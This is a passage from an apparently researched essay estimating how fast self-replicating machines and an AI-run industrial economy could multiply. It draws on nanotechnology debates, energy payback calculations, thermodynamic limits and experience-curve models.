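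In their survey, Freitas and Merkle also expect nanoscale replicators to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. They say these replicators could multiply a millionfold in about two and a half days, but the 20 doublings this requires would take under six hours at that speed. A specific design of their own is much slower than their general figure. By their account, it would have to replicate at least a thousand times faster to match organisms.

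Even supporters of self-replicating machines rarely produced detailed designs. J. Storrs Hall, who favoured molecular manufacturing, noted in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* "a really remarkable lack of even one detailed design" for a physical replicator of von Neumann's kind.

### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible. A chemical reaction depends on many atoms around the place where the bond forms. To control them all, a machine would need many manipulators there at once, and they would not fit because they too are made of atoms. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

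Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers, yet they make precise bonds by holding whole molecules in the right position. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He also argued that without an enzyme, just pushing two molecules together would not produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that plenty of chemistry works without water or enzymes, and that mechanical positioning would determine which molecules met and where.

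The ribosome disproves the claim that fat and sticky fingers make all molecular assembly impossible. It does not refute Smalley's later point, because it makes proteins, and Drexler's fast factories depend on a much wider range of chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee similarly concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and it recommended experiments.

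Experiments have supported Drexler on the principle but not on speed. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical force alone. Lewandowski and colleagues (2013) built an artificial molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order. The machine takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, nearly a million times as long as a ribosome takes.

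Zyvex tried a more gradual approach, in which one robotic arm would assemble others in exponentially growing numbers. In 2001 it won a $25 million US government contract to develop microscopic assemblers, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Its successor now sells equipment that removes individually chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, but this equipment is far from self-replicating.

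### What people have built

Several groups have reached phase A of the NASA plan, in which a machine assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. At Cornell University, Zykov and colleagues (2005) built robots from 10 cm cubes, each with its own motor and computer. A tower of four cubes built another tower in about two and a half minutes, which is faster than any bacterium can double. But the researchers had to supply finished cubes. Borgue and Hein note that other robotic replicators also rely on ready-made parts.

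Living parts give a similar result. Kriegman and colleagues (2021) put clusters of frog cells in a dish with loose frog cells, and the clusters pushed the loose ones into piles that became new clusters in about five days. With a shape designed by a computer program, the process continued for up to four generations. It stopped when the new clusters were too small to make more.

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, first built a 3D printer that could print about half of its own components, not counting nuts and bolts. It could not print its motors, circuit boards, metal rods or heated nozzle, and a person had to assemble it. The Czech company Prusa Research has used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for new ones. The number of these printers can grow only as fast as the company can buy the other parts and sell the finished machines,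 however quickly they print.

The Japanese company Fanuc has used its industrial robots to make more robots for decades, and parts of its plants can run for weeks without people. In 2025 the US companies Figure and Apptronik announced plans to have humanoid robots help build more humanoids. Robots can do much of the machining and assembly in such factories, but the factories still buy steel, chips and bearings from other companies, and no robot factory has come close to phase D.

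Synthetic cells face the same problem of closure. The simplest approach is to remove genes from a living bacterium. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced one to 473 genes. It replicated more slowly than the version they started from, doubling in about three hours instead of about one. Restoring 19 genes later cut this to about two hours. These cells also need a nutrient-rich broth and descend from living cells.

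Building a cell from separate molecules is harder. Lavickova and colleagues (2020) kept a cell-free mixture running for more than a day while it remade several of its own proteins, but they had to supply ribosomes and fresh chemicals. In 2025 a Harvard group led by Juan Pérez-Mercader made simple chemical sacs that grew and produced new sacs under green light, but the sacs had no genes or machinery for making proteins. As of 2025, nobody had reported a cell made from non-living parts that could copy all its own machinery and keep dividing.

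### How much a replication time on paper is worth

Calculations can show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful examples, and says such calculations can show a plausible route to a technology but not when it will exist. Tsiolkovsky's problem was also much simpler than estimating how long a factory would take to copy itself. His answer depended mainly on the exhaust speed and the share of the rocket that was fuel, whereas a replication time depends on every process in the factory, including any the designer overlooked.

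Designers have been too optimistic about timing. Bass wrote that Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototypes within months. In 2020 Borgue and Hein thought their partly self-replicating probe could launch within ten years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still calls self-replication a near-term capability. These delays are weak evidence of how fast a replicator would work, because hardly anyone has paid for a serious attempt, and Lackner and Wendt worked on their design in their spare time.

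Borgue and Hein name immature AI as the most prominent constraint on their design, since nobody could control a large automated factory far from Earth. A superintelligence would remove that constraint and could design the missing machines as well as run them, but it would still have to build and test equipment that makes chips, lasers and bearings on a small scale.

The factory designs make a replication time of months to a year plausible, but they add little to Binder's estimate for industry, because NASA assumed its one-year figure and the auxon figure leaves out chipmaking. Drexler's 17-minute replication time deserves less weight as a forecast. Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves that quickly from ready-made food, but no experiment has shown that diamond-like machines could do the same, or that they could make everything else a buildout needs.

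## How fast could machines multiply within the limits of physics?

Designs for lunar factories and molecular assemblers give replication times that depend on processes nobody has worked out. Energy allows a firmer calculation, because every machine takes energy to make, however it works. Once a buildout has outgrown existing power stations, it can expand only as fast as its own power supply. That supply can't expand faster than it produces the energy needed to build more of it.

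### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to make. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all its output went into making more panels and energy were the only limit, the number of panels would double in about a week. More robots or better managers would speed this up only if they reduced the energy needed to make each panel or increased the power it produces.

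An economy powered by ordinary solar panels would grow more slowly than one using today's fuels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a US economy in which robots do all the work, plants run at emergency utilisation and nobody builds offices or other facilities for human workers. He then replaces all fossil fuels with solar electricity. Electricity generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year and doubles in 17 months. With today's fuels, it grows at 1.15 a year and doubles in seven months, before any allowance for construction delays.

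A long buildout would eventually need an energy source other than fossil fuels. Binder thinks nuclear plants could in theory repay the energy used to build them in days or weeks, but they are large and take a long time to build. He therefore asks how short the energy payback time of a solar power system could become. That time depends on how many kilograms of material the system needs per watt and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram.

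### The least energy a material needs

Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least a certain amount of energy, whatever method a steelworks uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) defines this thermodynamic minimum as the least energy a process requires under ideal conditions, which commercial plants typically cannot reach. Engineers can calculate it from standard chemical tables. According to Binder, it is about 7 MJ for a kilogram of steel and 29 MJ for a kilogram of aluminium. An ideal process would run infinitely slowly, so a plant producing metal quickly will always need more.

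Binder argues that the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figures for "world best practice", meaning the most efficient processes in commercial use anywhere. He adds that decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio.

The aluminium study by the U.S. Department of Energy shows more room for improvement because it covers typical American plants and includes steps such as melting, casting and shaping. Its figures imply that these plants used about four times the minimum energy in 2010. The best available technology would reduce this to about three times the minimum, and methods still under development would reduce it to about two. For steelmaking, the U.S. Department of Energy (2013) found that two energy-intensive steps, clumping fine ore and baking coal into coke, are not theoretically necessary.

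Saving energy usually requires more equipment, such as extra stages for recovering heat. An economy trying to grow quickly would have to build that equipment, so the most efficient smelter might not be the one that lets it grow fastest. Some materials also take far more energy to produce than the theoretical minimum, for reasons that are hard to change. Copper ore, for example, contains so little copper that digging and crushing the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry.

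Better smelting could therefore shorten a power system's payback time by a factor of two or three, but not 50. To cut it from a year to days, designers would have to use much less material.

### A power system that weighs very little

An ordinary glass-covered solar panel weighs about 11 kg per square metre and lasts 25 years or more. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, most panels would be only weeks old, so Binder designs every part to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and weighs 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The plastic encloses two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a micrometre catches about 99% of the light it can use.

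Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of the sunlight at a sunny site to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves an average of 40 watts per square metre. The film takes 4.1 MJ per square metre to make, and it generates that much energy in about 1.2 days.

Most of the energy cost lies elsewhere. Binder's main design sends power 1,000 km and stores enough to run through the night.

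| Part of the system | Payback time with today's material energies | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km power line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Overnight storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole system | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The film takes longer here to deliver as much energy as was used to make it, because the battery and power line lose some of its output, so each watt that reaches a factory requires more film.

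The power line needs about 3 kg of aluminium wire and 13 kg of steel for towers per kilowatt it carries. The payback time for the whole system would fall to 4.3 days if factories stood beside the solar fields, and rise to 28 days if the power had to travel 3,000 km. Factory location therefore affects payback time more than any likely improvement in the film would.

A battery usually takes several times as much energy to build as it can store, because the strength of chemical bonds both limits how much energy a material can hold and determines how much energy the material takes to make. Binder avoids part of this energy use with iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. The ore takes almost no energy to produce, but the rest of the battery takes more, so each megajoule of storage capacity requires 3.8 MJ to build. The battery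 returns only about 55% of the electricity put into it.

Leaving out the battery would not shorten the payback time over long distances. The power line would carry nothing at night and a large peak at noon, so it would need about 2.5 times as much wire. Over 1,000 km, the payback time would be 12.3 days, slightly longer than with a battery.

The 3.4-day figure is a theoretical limit for this design, since no real plant could make its materials at the thermodynamic minimum. The 10.4-day figure is more useful because it assumes today's energy use per kilogram of material, including 13 MJ for steel and 76 MJ for aluminium. That time is short almost entirely because the design uses less material.

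### Including the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days includes the energy used to make the film, cables and batteries, but not the energy used to build the smelters, chip plants and trucks that produce and deliver them. Building a smelter takes very little energy compared with what it uses over several decades of operation. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, a typical smelter would be only a few weeks old, so the energy used to build it would matter much more.

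Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year would take about 2.6 million MJ to build. It would produce 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 million MJ, so its breakeven time is about 16 days.

Suppose one step in making the power system adds t days to the payback time and uses plants with a breakeven time of b days. If everything grows at a rate g, those plants must multiply at the same rate, and the energy for building them adds another gbt days. Aluminium smelting has a t of about 3 days, and its bt is about 46 days². Adding up bt for all 36 kinds of plant gives 154 days².

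The full payback time is then 10.4 + 154g days. Since the growth rate is one divided by the payback time,

1 = 10.4g + 154g².

The positive solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day,

which gives a doubling time of 13 days. At that speed, about 56% of the electricity goes into expanding the power system and 44% into building more plants. If the plants were free, the system would double in about seven days.

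Binder used Claude to work out the lightest plant that could do each job, so these sizes are the least certain part of the calculation. Most of the plants are one to six times lighter than today's equivalents. The result is not very sensitive to their sizes. If every plant took ten times as much energy to build, the 154 would become 1,540 and the doubling time would rise to 31 days, not 130. Binder also repeated the calculation with the capital that US industries and all their suppliers actually use, and got 32 days.

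### Delays at high growth rates

Delays matter much more at this speed than in an economy that doubles every year. If a part starts working L days after someone uses energy to make it, the delay multiplies its effective cost by

e^(gL).

A ten-day delay raises the cost of a part by about 70% at a growth rate of 0.054 a day, compared with 2% at one doubling a year.

Binder estimates that most physical processing steps would take hours if robots were plentiful and materials never waited in storage. Purifying copper and nickel would take about a week, but the system needs little of either. Night is harder to work around, because a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Building the plants would take longer. Binder allows two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they heat up too fast.

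| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The last column still assumes that materials spend no time in transit between plants. Binder finds that the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across the four designs, even with a transport delay of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain. Twelve days is about as long as a fast container ship takes to cross the Pacific. He expects a superhuman planner to cut most of these delays to less than a day.

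Building an aluminium smelter in five weeks would be extraordinary by present standards, and far faster than Tesla built its Shanghai car plant. But even if every plant took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the equation for the main design would give a doubling time of about 33 days rather than years.

In those six months the power system would grow more than 40-fold, so its planners would have to start building factories for a system 40 times as large as the one they had. The calculation shows that there would be enough energy to do this, but not that there would be enough cranes, robots or machine tools.

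### Other industries

Binder's calculation gives an upper limit on how fast an economy that depends on this kind of power system could grow. It assumes that robots, machine tools and computing are otherwise free, so including them could only slow growth. It is not a forecast of how fast the whole economy would grow, and it is not a proven limit for every power system, because somebody might find a lighter design.

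In his figures for present technology and fuels, the slowest sector, oil and gas extraction, has a payback time of about six weeks. But the whole economy takes seven months to double, because the industries that supply one another all have to multiply together.

Binder also calculates that if energy were free, the economy's growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Lightweight solar power would therefore not be enough to make industry double in weeks. Engineers would also have to redesign machine tools, vehicles and buildings just as drastically.

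Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips might. These products have long supply chains, and it is much harder to work out from basic physics how quickly anyone could make them. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 50-fold in the 90 days it takes to make an advanced chip. Chipmakers would have to start about 50 times as many chips as the economy needed that day, in factories they had begun building even earlier. Simpler chips might be faster to make, but nobody has done a calculation for robots or computing comparable to Binder's for power.

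Some parts of the power system also remain unproven. Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no company makes them at close to the necessary scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year is nearly 9,000 hours. Binder says simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

Durability matters less when growth is this fast. If the film failed after three months, a system doubling every 13 days would be more than 100 times larger by then, and replacing the old film would take less than 1% of the new production. If something else slowed growth to one doubling a year, the economy would constantly have to replace a large part of its film, and would do better with heavier panels.

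A superintelligence with plenty of robots could probably build a power system that doubled in a month or two. The design needs no new physics, and the system would still grow far faster than today's solar industry even if the factory estimates were far off. It is much less certain that other industries could keep up. The calculation removes energy as a good reason to rule out growth as fast as a rat population's, but it gives little evidence that a complete industrial economy could grow that fast.

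### Machines that work where the sunlight falls

Atomically precise manufacturing would not remove the physical limits on moving and storing energy. Binder argues that batteries made by molecular machines would still store energy in chemical bonds, and that wires made by them would still lose power to resistance. If such machines had to send power across a country and keep working overnight, he expects the doubling time to remain on the scale of weeks.

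The limit changes if very small machines do all their work where they collect the light, as algae do. They would need no power lines, and if they rested at night they would need little storage. The thickness of the solar collector would then determine how long it takes to collect the energy used to build it. Binder says that in this case energy requirements alone cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days.

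Energy requirements alone may not rule out doubling times of hours. In a solar film weighing 100 grams per square metre, the two perovskite layers make up only about 5 grams. In about two hours of average sunlight, they would generate as much energy as it took to make them. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria also double in about two hours. But bare perovskite would soon fail outdoors, and it can't manufacture anything. A self-replicating system would also need protection, wiring and machinery, all of which add mass.

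A similar calculation applies to the replicator that Drexler thought could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Making a kilogram of solid carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 MJ. With 40 watts per square metre, carbon machines could double every 1,000 seconds only if they weighed less than 2 grams per square metre, equivalent to a layer of diamond about half a micrometre thick. A thicker layer would need another source of energy. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of ready-made chemicals, so its speed, like that of bacteria in broth, would depend on an outside supply.

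Binder doubts that anything like algae could run an industrial economy, since algae can't generate electricity or build large rigid structures. This objection is weaker against machines designed to grow the way algae do. Such machines could grow locally for many generations and then switch to building larger equipment, though that equipment would multiply more slowly. Nobody has designed such a system in enough detail to estimate its overall doubling time.

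### The heat of self-replication

The second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy (a measure of disorder) cannot decrease, might seem to set a more general limit. A machine or organism that builds an orderly copy of itself must create disorder elsewhere, usually by giving off heat. England (2013) calculated how much heat this must release in *Statistical physics of self-replication*.

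His argument compares a process with its reverse. One bacterium readily becomes two, but two bacteria essentially never turn back into one bacterium and its food. The less likely the reverse process is, the more entropy the forward process must produce. Suppose a simple replicator copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its raw materials at a rate δ. Each act of copying must then produce entropy of at least

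ln(g/δ).

One unit of this entropy corresponds to about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature.

For a small molecule, the limit can matter. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour by forming a single chemical bond. He estimated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it actually releases about 10. DNA lasts much longer than RNA, so δ is smaller and the minimum rises to 16. The same reaction would therefore not release enough energy to copy DNA at that speed. Cells copy DNA much faster than this, but they use enzymes and additional chemical energy.

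The formula still sets no maximum speed, because it restricts only the ratio of g to δ. England notes that growth could become arbitrarily fast for the same energy if the copies also fell apart faster. Even with δ fixed, the minimum energy rises only with the logarithm of g, so copying a thousand times as fast adds only about seven units per copy.

England applied the same reasoning to *E. coli*. He could not calculate the chance of a bacterium turning back into food, but argued it must be smaller than the chance of all its 1.6 billion protein bonds breaking by themselves. This gives a minimum of about 42 units of heat per bond, while a real cell gives off 220. The minimum depends on how one imagines the cell falling apart, and an earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), put it at about 75.

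Either way, the second law allows much faster growth. Cutting the division time in England's formula from 20 minutes to two raises the minimum heat released by only about a tenth. MIT News reported the result as showing that bacteria could in theory grow dramatically faster than they do.

Physicists have questioned what England's result means for real organisms. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the general relation between heat and irreversibility differently and considered its physical basis sound. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also accepts that relation but argues that England's formula cannot connect it to a population's growth and decay.

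The objection is that a dead bacterium breaks down into waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. This process is unrelated to how it grew, so its death rate puts no useful limit on its growth. Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator can't have both a fixed rate of copying and a fixed rate of turning back into its raw materials. If it did, the minimum heat per copy would increase without limit as the population grew, even though the copying reaction stayed the same.

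About one in 2,000 *E. coli* die per generation. At that rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units for the whole cell, while the cell actually produces about 330 billion. The minimum is less than the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel.

The same objection applies to machines, since a broken robot becomes scrap rather than turning back into the ore and electricity that went into it. Even England's much stricter estimate for *E. coli* would hardly slow a buildout. It comes to about 1 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry bacteria, while separating the iron for a kilogram of steel from its ore takes about 7 MJ, and a kilogram of aluminium takes about 29 MJ. The energy needed to make materials and deliver power would limit machines like these long before the minimum heat of copying did.

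## Could growth that starts at industrial speed reach biological speed?

Industry without human labour would double in about a year, while physics seems to allow some machines to double in weeks or even days. Both estimates could be right if a buildout begins at industrial speed and then accelerates. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, describes a progression like this, from AI-directed human workers to autonomous replicators to atomically precise manufacturing, and discusses the case for weekly doublings. To go from doubling every year to doubling every three days, a little slower than fruit flies, growth would have to become about 120 times faster.

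### Experience curves

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed to build one more fell by 20%. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that researchers later found the same pattern across whole industries, including energy. An experience curve plots this fall in unit cost against cumulative production, the total ever made. Its usual form is

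c = aX^(−b),

where c is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative production and a is the cost of the first unit. The learning rate, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it, is the share by which cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). If cost halves after every k doublings, then b = 1/k. Wright's 20% corresponds to a k of about 3.

Davidson and Hadshar apply this to robots. If machines cost half as much to make, they pay for themselves in half the time, and their growth rate doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so its note collects figures from other sectors. Many come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), and others from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

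| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2–10 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Bloom and colleagues |
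| Robots | 1 | ARK Invest |

Bloom and colleagues counted cumulative research rather than units produced, which explains part of the extraordinary figure for Moore's law. Measured by units produced, hardware such as transistors and memory chips needed one to 2.5 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar combine the two measures by assuming that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did, and they settle on one to five doublings for robots.

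### How quickly growth would accelerate

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every k doublings. The n-th doubling after the first then takes 2^(−n/k) years. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives

1/(1 − 2^(−1/k)) years,

which is one year divided by the learning rate.

| k | Learning rate | Time for all doublings | Doublings before one takes three days | Growth by then |
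|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 7 | 120-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 4.8 years | 21 | 2 million-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 7.7 years | 35 | 30 billion-fold |

The first k doublings, when the machines are still much like today's, take half of the total time. With k = 3, it takes about 4.4 years to reach a doubling time of one month, and only four more months to reach three days. The starting speed therefore matters a great deal. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, every time in the table would double.

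Taken literally, the formula gives infinite growth in finite time, so it must fail at some point. Even if it held long enough to reach three-day doublings, the Earth might not have room for the growth required.

### How many doublings would fit on Earth?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots, assuming that 5% of the sunlight reaching it could power them and that each uses 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought published the note, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double 30 times. By then a doubling would take about six days with k = 5, nine hours with k = 3, and less than a second with k = 1.

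The result depends heavily on the starting number of robots. A one-year doubling time describes an industry in which machines do all the work, and 100,000 humanoids could not staff one, though a billion might. The 100-watt figure also leaves out the energy used by the mines, mills and factories that the robots would run. People now use about 20 terawatts (TW) of energy, and 5% of sunlight is roughly 10,000 TW, so an industry that used energy as intensively as today's could grow only 500-fold.

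| Size of the stock when a doubling takes one year | Room to grow | Final doubling, k = 1 | Final doubling, k = 3 | Final doubling, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 robots | 1 billion-fold | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours | 6 days |
| 1 billion robots | 100,000-fold | 5 minutes | 8 days | 5 weeks |
| Today's energy use | 500-fold | 18 hours | 7 weeks | 15 weeks |

Starting with a small automated sector would leave room for more doublings, but the sector would learn less from the early ones. A sector that began at a thousandth of the size of present industry would roughly match it after ten doublings, yet would have added only a few per cent to all the steel people have ever made. Experience would quickly lower the cost of new products such as robots, but experience alone would hardly lower the cost of steel. Machines that needed less energy would also leave room for more doublings, and the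 lightweight designs for solar power suggest that large savings are possible.

The 5% figure is generous. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's solar film would have to cover all the world's land to supply 6,000 TW. Fusion or nuclear power would need far less land, but at 10,000 TW it would release about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

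The summary of Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours describes waste heat as the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around. Keeping the warming from fusion or nuclear power to about 1°C would mean stopping at roughly 600 TW, 30 times today's energy use. At that point, with k = 3, a doubling would still take about four months. A superintelligence that didn't care about people could let the planet get much hotter, though its machines would need cooling. It could also expand into space, where sunlight and minerals are more plentiful.

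Minerals would become a problem sooner but are easier to replace. Binder calculates that his solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, and that 1,000 TW would require about 880 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of today's reserves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and solar cells without caesium should be possible. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

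The Earth therefore has room for a large acceleration, but Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate of a few hours per doubling is too fast for a buildout that resembles present industry. With k between three and five, such a buildout would more likely reach a doubling time of weeks or months before it ran short of energy. Doubling in days would require unusually fast learning, much lower energy use or a different kind of machine.

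### Does production cause the fall in cost?

This calculation assumes that machines get cheaper because more of them are made. Nagy and colleagues tested that idea on 62 technologies, using the earlier part of each 10- to 39-year record to forecast the later part. Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, forecast only slightly better than a rule in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

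The two rules performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially, and either rule fits when production and cost both follow smooth exponential trends. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that telling the rules apart would require cumulative production to grow very unevenly, which it seldom does.

The two rules would give quite different results in a buildout. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the growth rate doubled on that schedule, however many robots there were, the stock would take about four to eight years to grow 100,000-fold, and a doubling would still take one to three months at the end. Under Wright's law with k = 3, a doubling would take eight days by the end of the same expansion. A superintelligence might speed up the yearly trend too, but through better research,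 not by building more robots.

Nagy and colleagues also found that yearly output predicted cost nearly as well as cumulative output did, which suggests that economies of scale explain much of the fall in cost. A buildout would get those gains as its plants grew, but the gains would probably run out once the plants reached their most efficient size.

Reaching three-day doublings with k = 3 means extrapolating over 21 doublings of cumulative production. If a technology's cumulative production grew 10% a year for 39 years, it would double fewer than six times. Forecast errors are large even over shorter ranges. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

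Some experience curves have also stopped falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) traces the costs of American coal power back to the 1880s. The cost of building a plant fell until about 1970, rose until about 1990, and then levelled off. Coal showed no long-term tendency to get cheaper, so fuel costs limited how far the price of electricity could fall.

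An industrial system could have floors like this too. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies learning only to the parts of a plant expected to benefit from repetition, such as magnet modules. Suppose half of a buildout's original payback time came from parts with k = 1 and half from parts with k = 5. After ten doublings, the doubling time would be about 46 days, compared with nine hours if every part had k = 1. If a tenth of the original payback time never improved, the doubling time could never fall below about five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a slow-learning type of capital could hold growth back, but their calculation doesn't include one.

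### Cheaper machines are not always faster to copy

Experience curves measure cost, but the speed of a buildout depends on how much capital each unit of output requires and how long that capital takes to build. Wright measured hours of labour, which would matter little once robots did the work. In Binder's historical tables, the growth rate that American industry could reach with free labour fell even as many goods became much cheaper to make. This decline is strong evidence that falling costs need not shorten the time industry takes to copy itself, although an automated economy would have different incentives.

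Construction delays would also hold growth back. Suppose an economy doubles once a year with a six-month construction delay. If its machines became 100 times more productive and the delay stayed the same, it would double in about six weeks, only eight times faster. To reach three-day doublings, the builders would also have to shorten the delay to days.

Practice shortens construction, as it did in wartime shipyards. But each further cut requires solving different problems, such as how quickly concrete sets or how fast a furnace lining can heat up without cracking. The sector figures provide no evidence about how fast these times would fall.

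### Would a superintelligence learn more from each machine?

The sector figures also come from industries where people did the learning. In an online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader argued that k should be lower for a superintelligence, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience to find the same improvement.

Davidson replied that this would probably be a one-off gain. Suppose a superintelligence learned ten times as much as people do from every experiment and every robot built. It might then reach one-month doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but each further improvement would still require the same number of doublings.

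With k = 3, a one-off tenfold gain would make growth about twice as fast and cut the total time from 4.8 years to a little over two. Permanently lowering k from 3 to 1.5 would save about as much time, but it would reduce the growth needed for three-day doublings much more, from 2 million-fold to about 1,300-fold. The one-off gain would reduce it only to about 200,000-fold.

The reader asked Davidson to imagine a robot company run by ten-year-olds, who seem unlikely to match skilled engineers just by building ten times as many robots. Davidson thought the children would stop improving much earlier. By the same reasoning, people might follow the same curve as a superintelligence until they reached a plateau that it would pass. He saw no reason to expect the superintelligence's curve to be permanently steeper, which would make its advantage per machine keep growing, from tenfold to more than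 a thousandfold.

The reader answered that large ratios are common when understanding replaces trial and error. Earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures to make a rope bridge that holds the required weight, which modern engineers can do at the first attempt. Davidson accepted that a superintelligence might gain an advantage of perhaps 10,000 to one by finding new ways to organise research, and that such a gain could arrive gradually and look like a steeper curve.

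Davidson's objection to a permanently steeper curve is sound, but a buildout would not need one, because getting from a year to three days takes only seven halvings. With k = 1.5, the superintelligence's advantage per machine would reach about a thousandfold by the end, large but within the range Davidson accepted. Nobody has measured how learning in manufacturing depends on intelligence at this level, so the choice between a one-off gain and a steeper curve remains a guess. In either case, a better design would speed up growth only after it was built, and today's machines would have to build the first copies.

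### Reaching fast replicators through research

A buildout might not have to follow an experience curve. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* distinguishes learning by doing from learning by research, and explains that forecasters usually combine them only because they lack the data to separate them. A superintelligence could separate them in practice by running more copies of itself to expand its research long before it had many robots.

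The amount of research needed depends on the technology. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy implies that a 120-fold improvement would require about 2 million times as much cumulative research as people have done so far, while their figure for chips implies less than three times as much. Neither figure applies well to inventing a new kind of replicator, but the gap between them shows why people who expect smelters and assembly lines to improve gradually can disagree so strongly with people who expect a leap to molecular machines.

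If research alone produced a one-gram replicator that doubled every three days, it could, like Nesov's insects, reach a billion tonnes within months, provided it had enough energy and raw material. Several readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note asked why a superintelligence would build large robots first. Davidson agreed that it might skip them and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar also say in the note that growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion.

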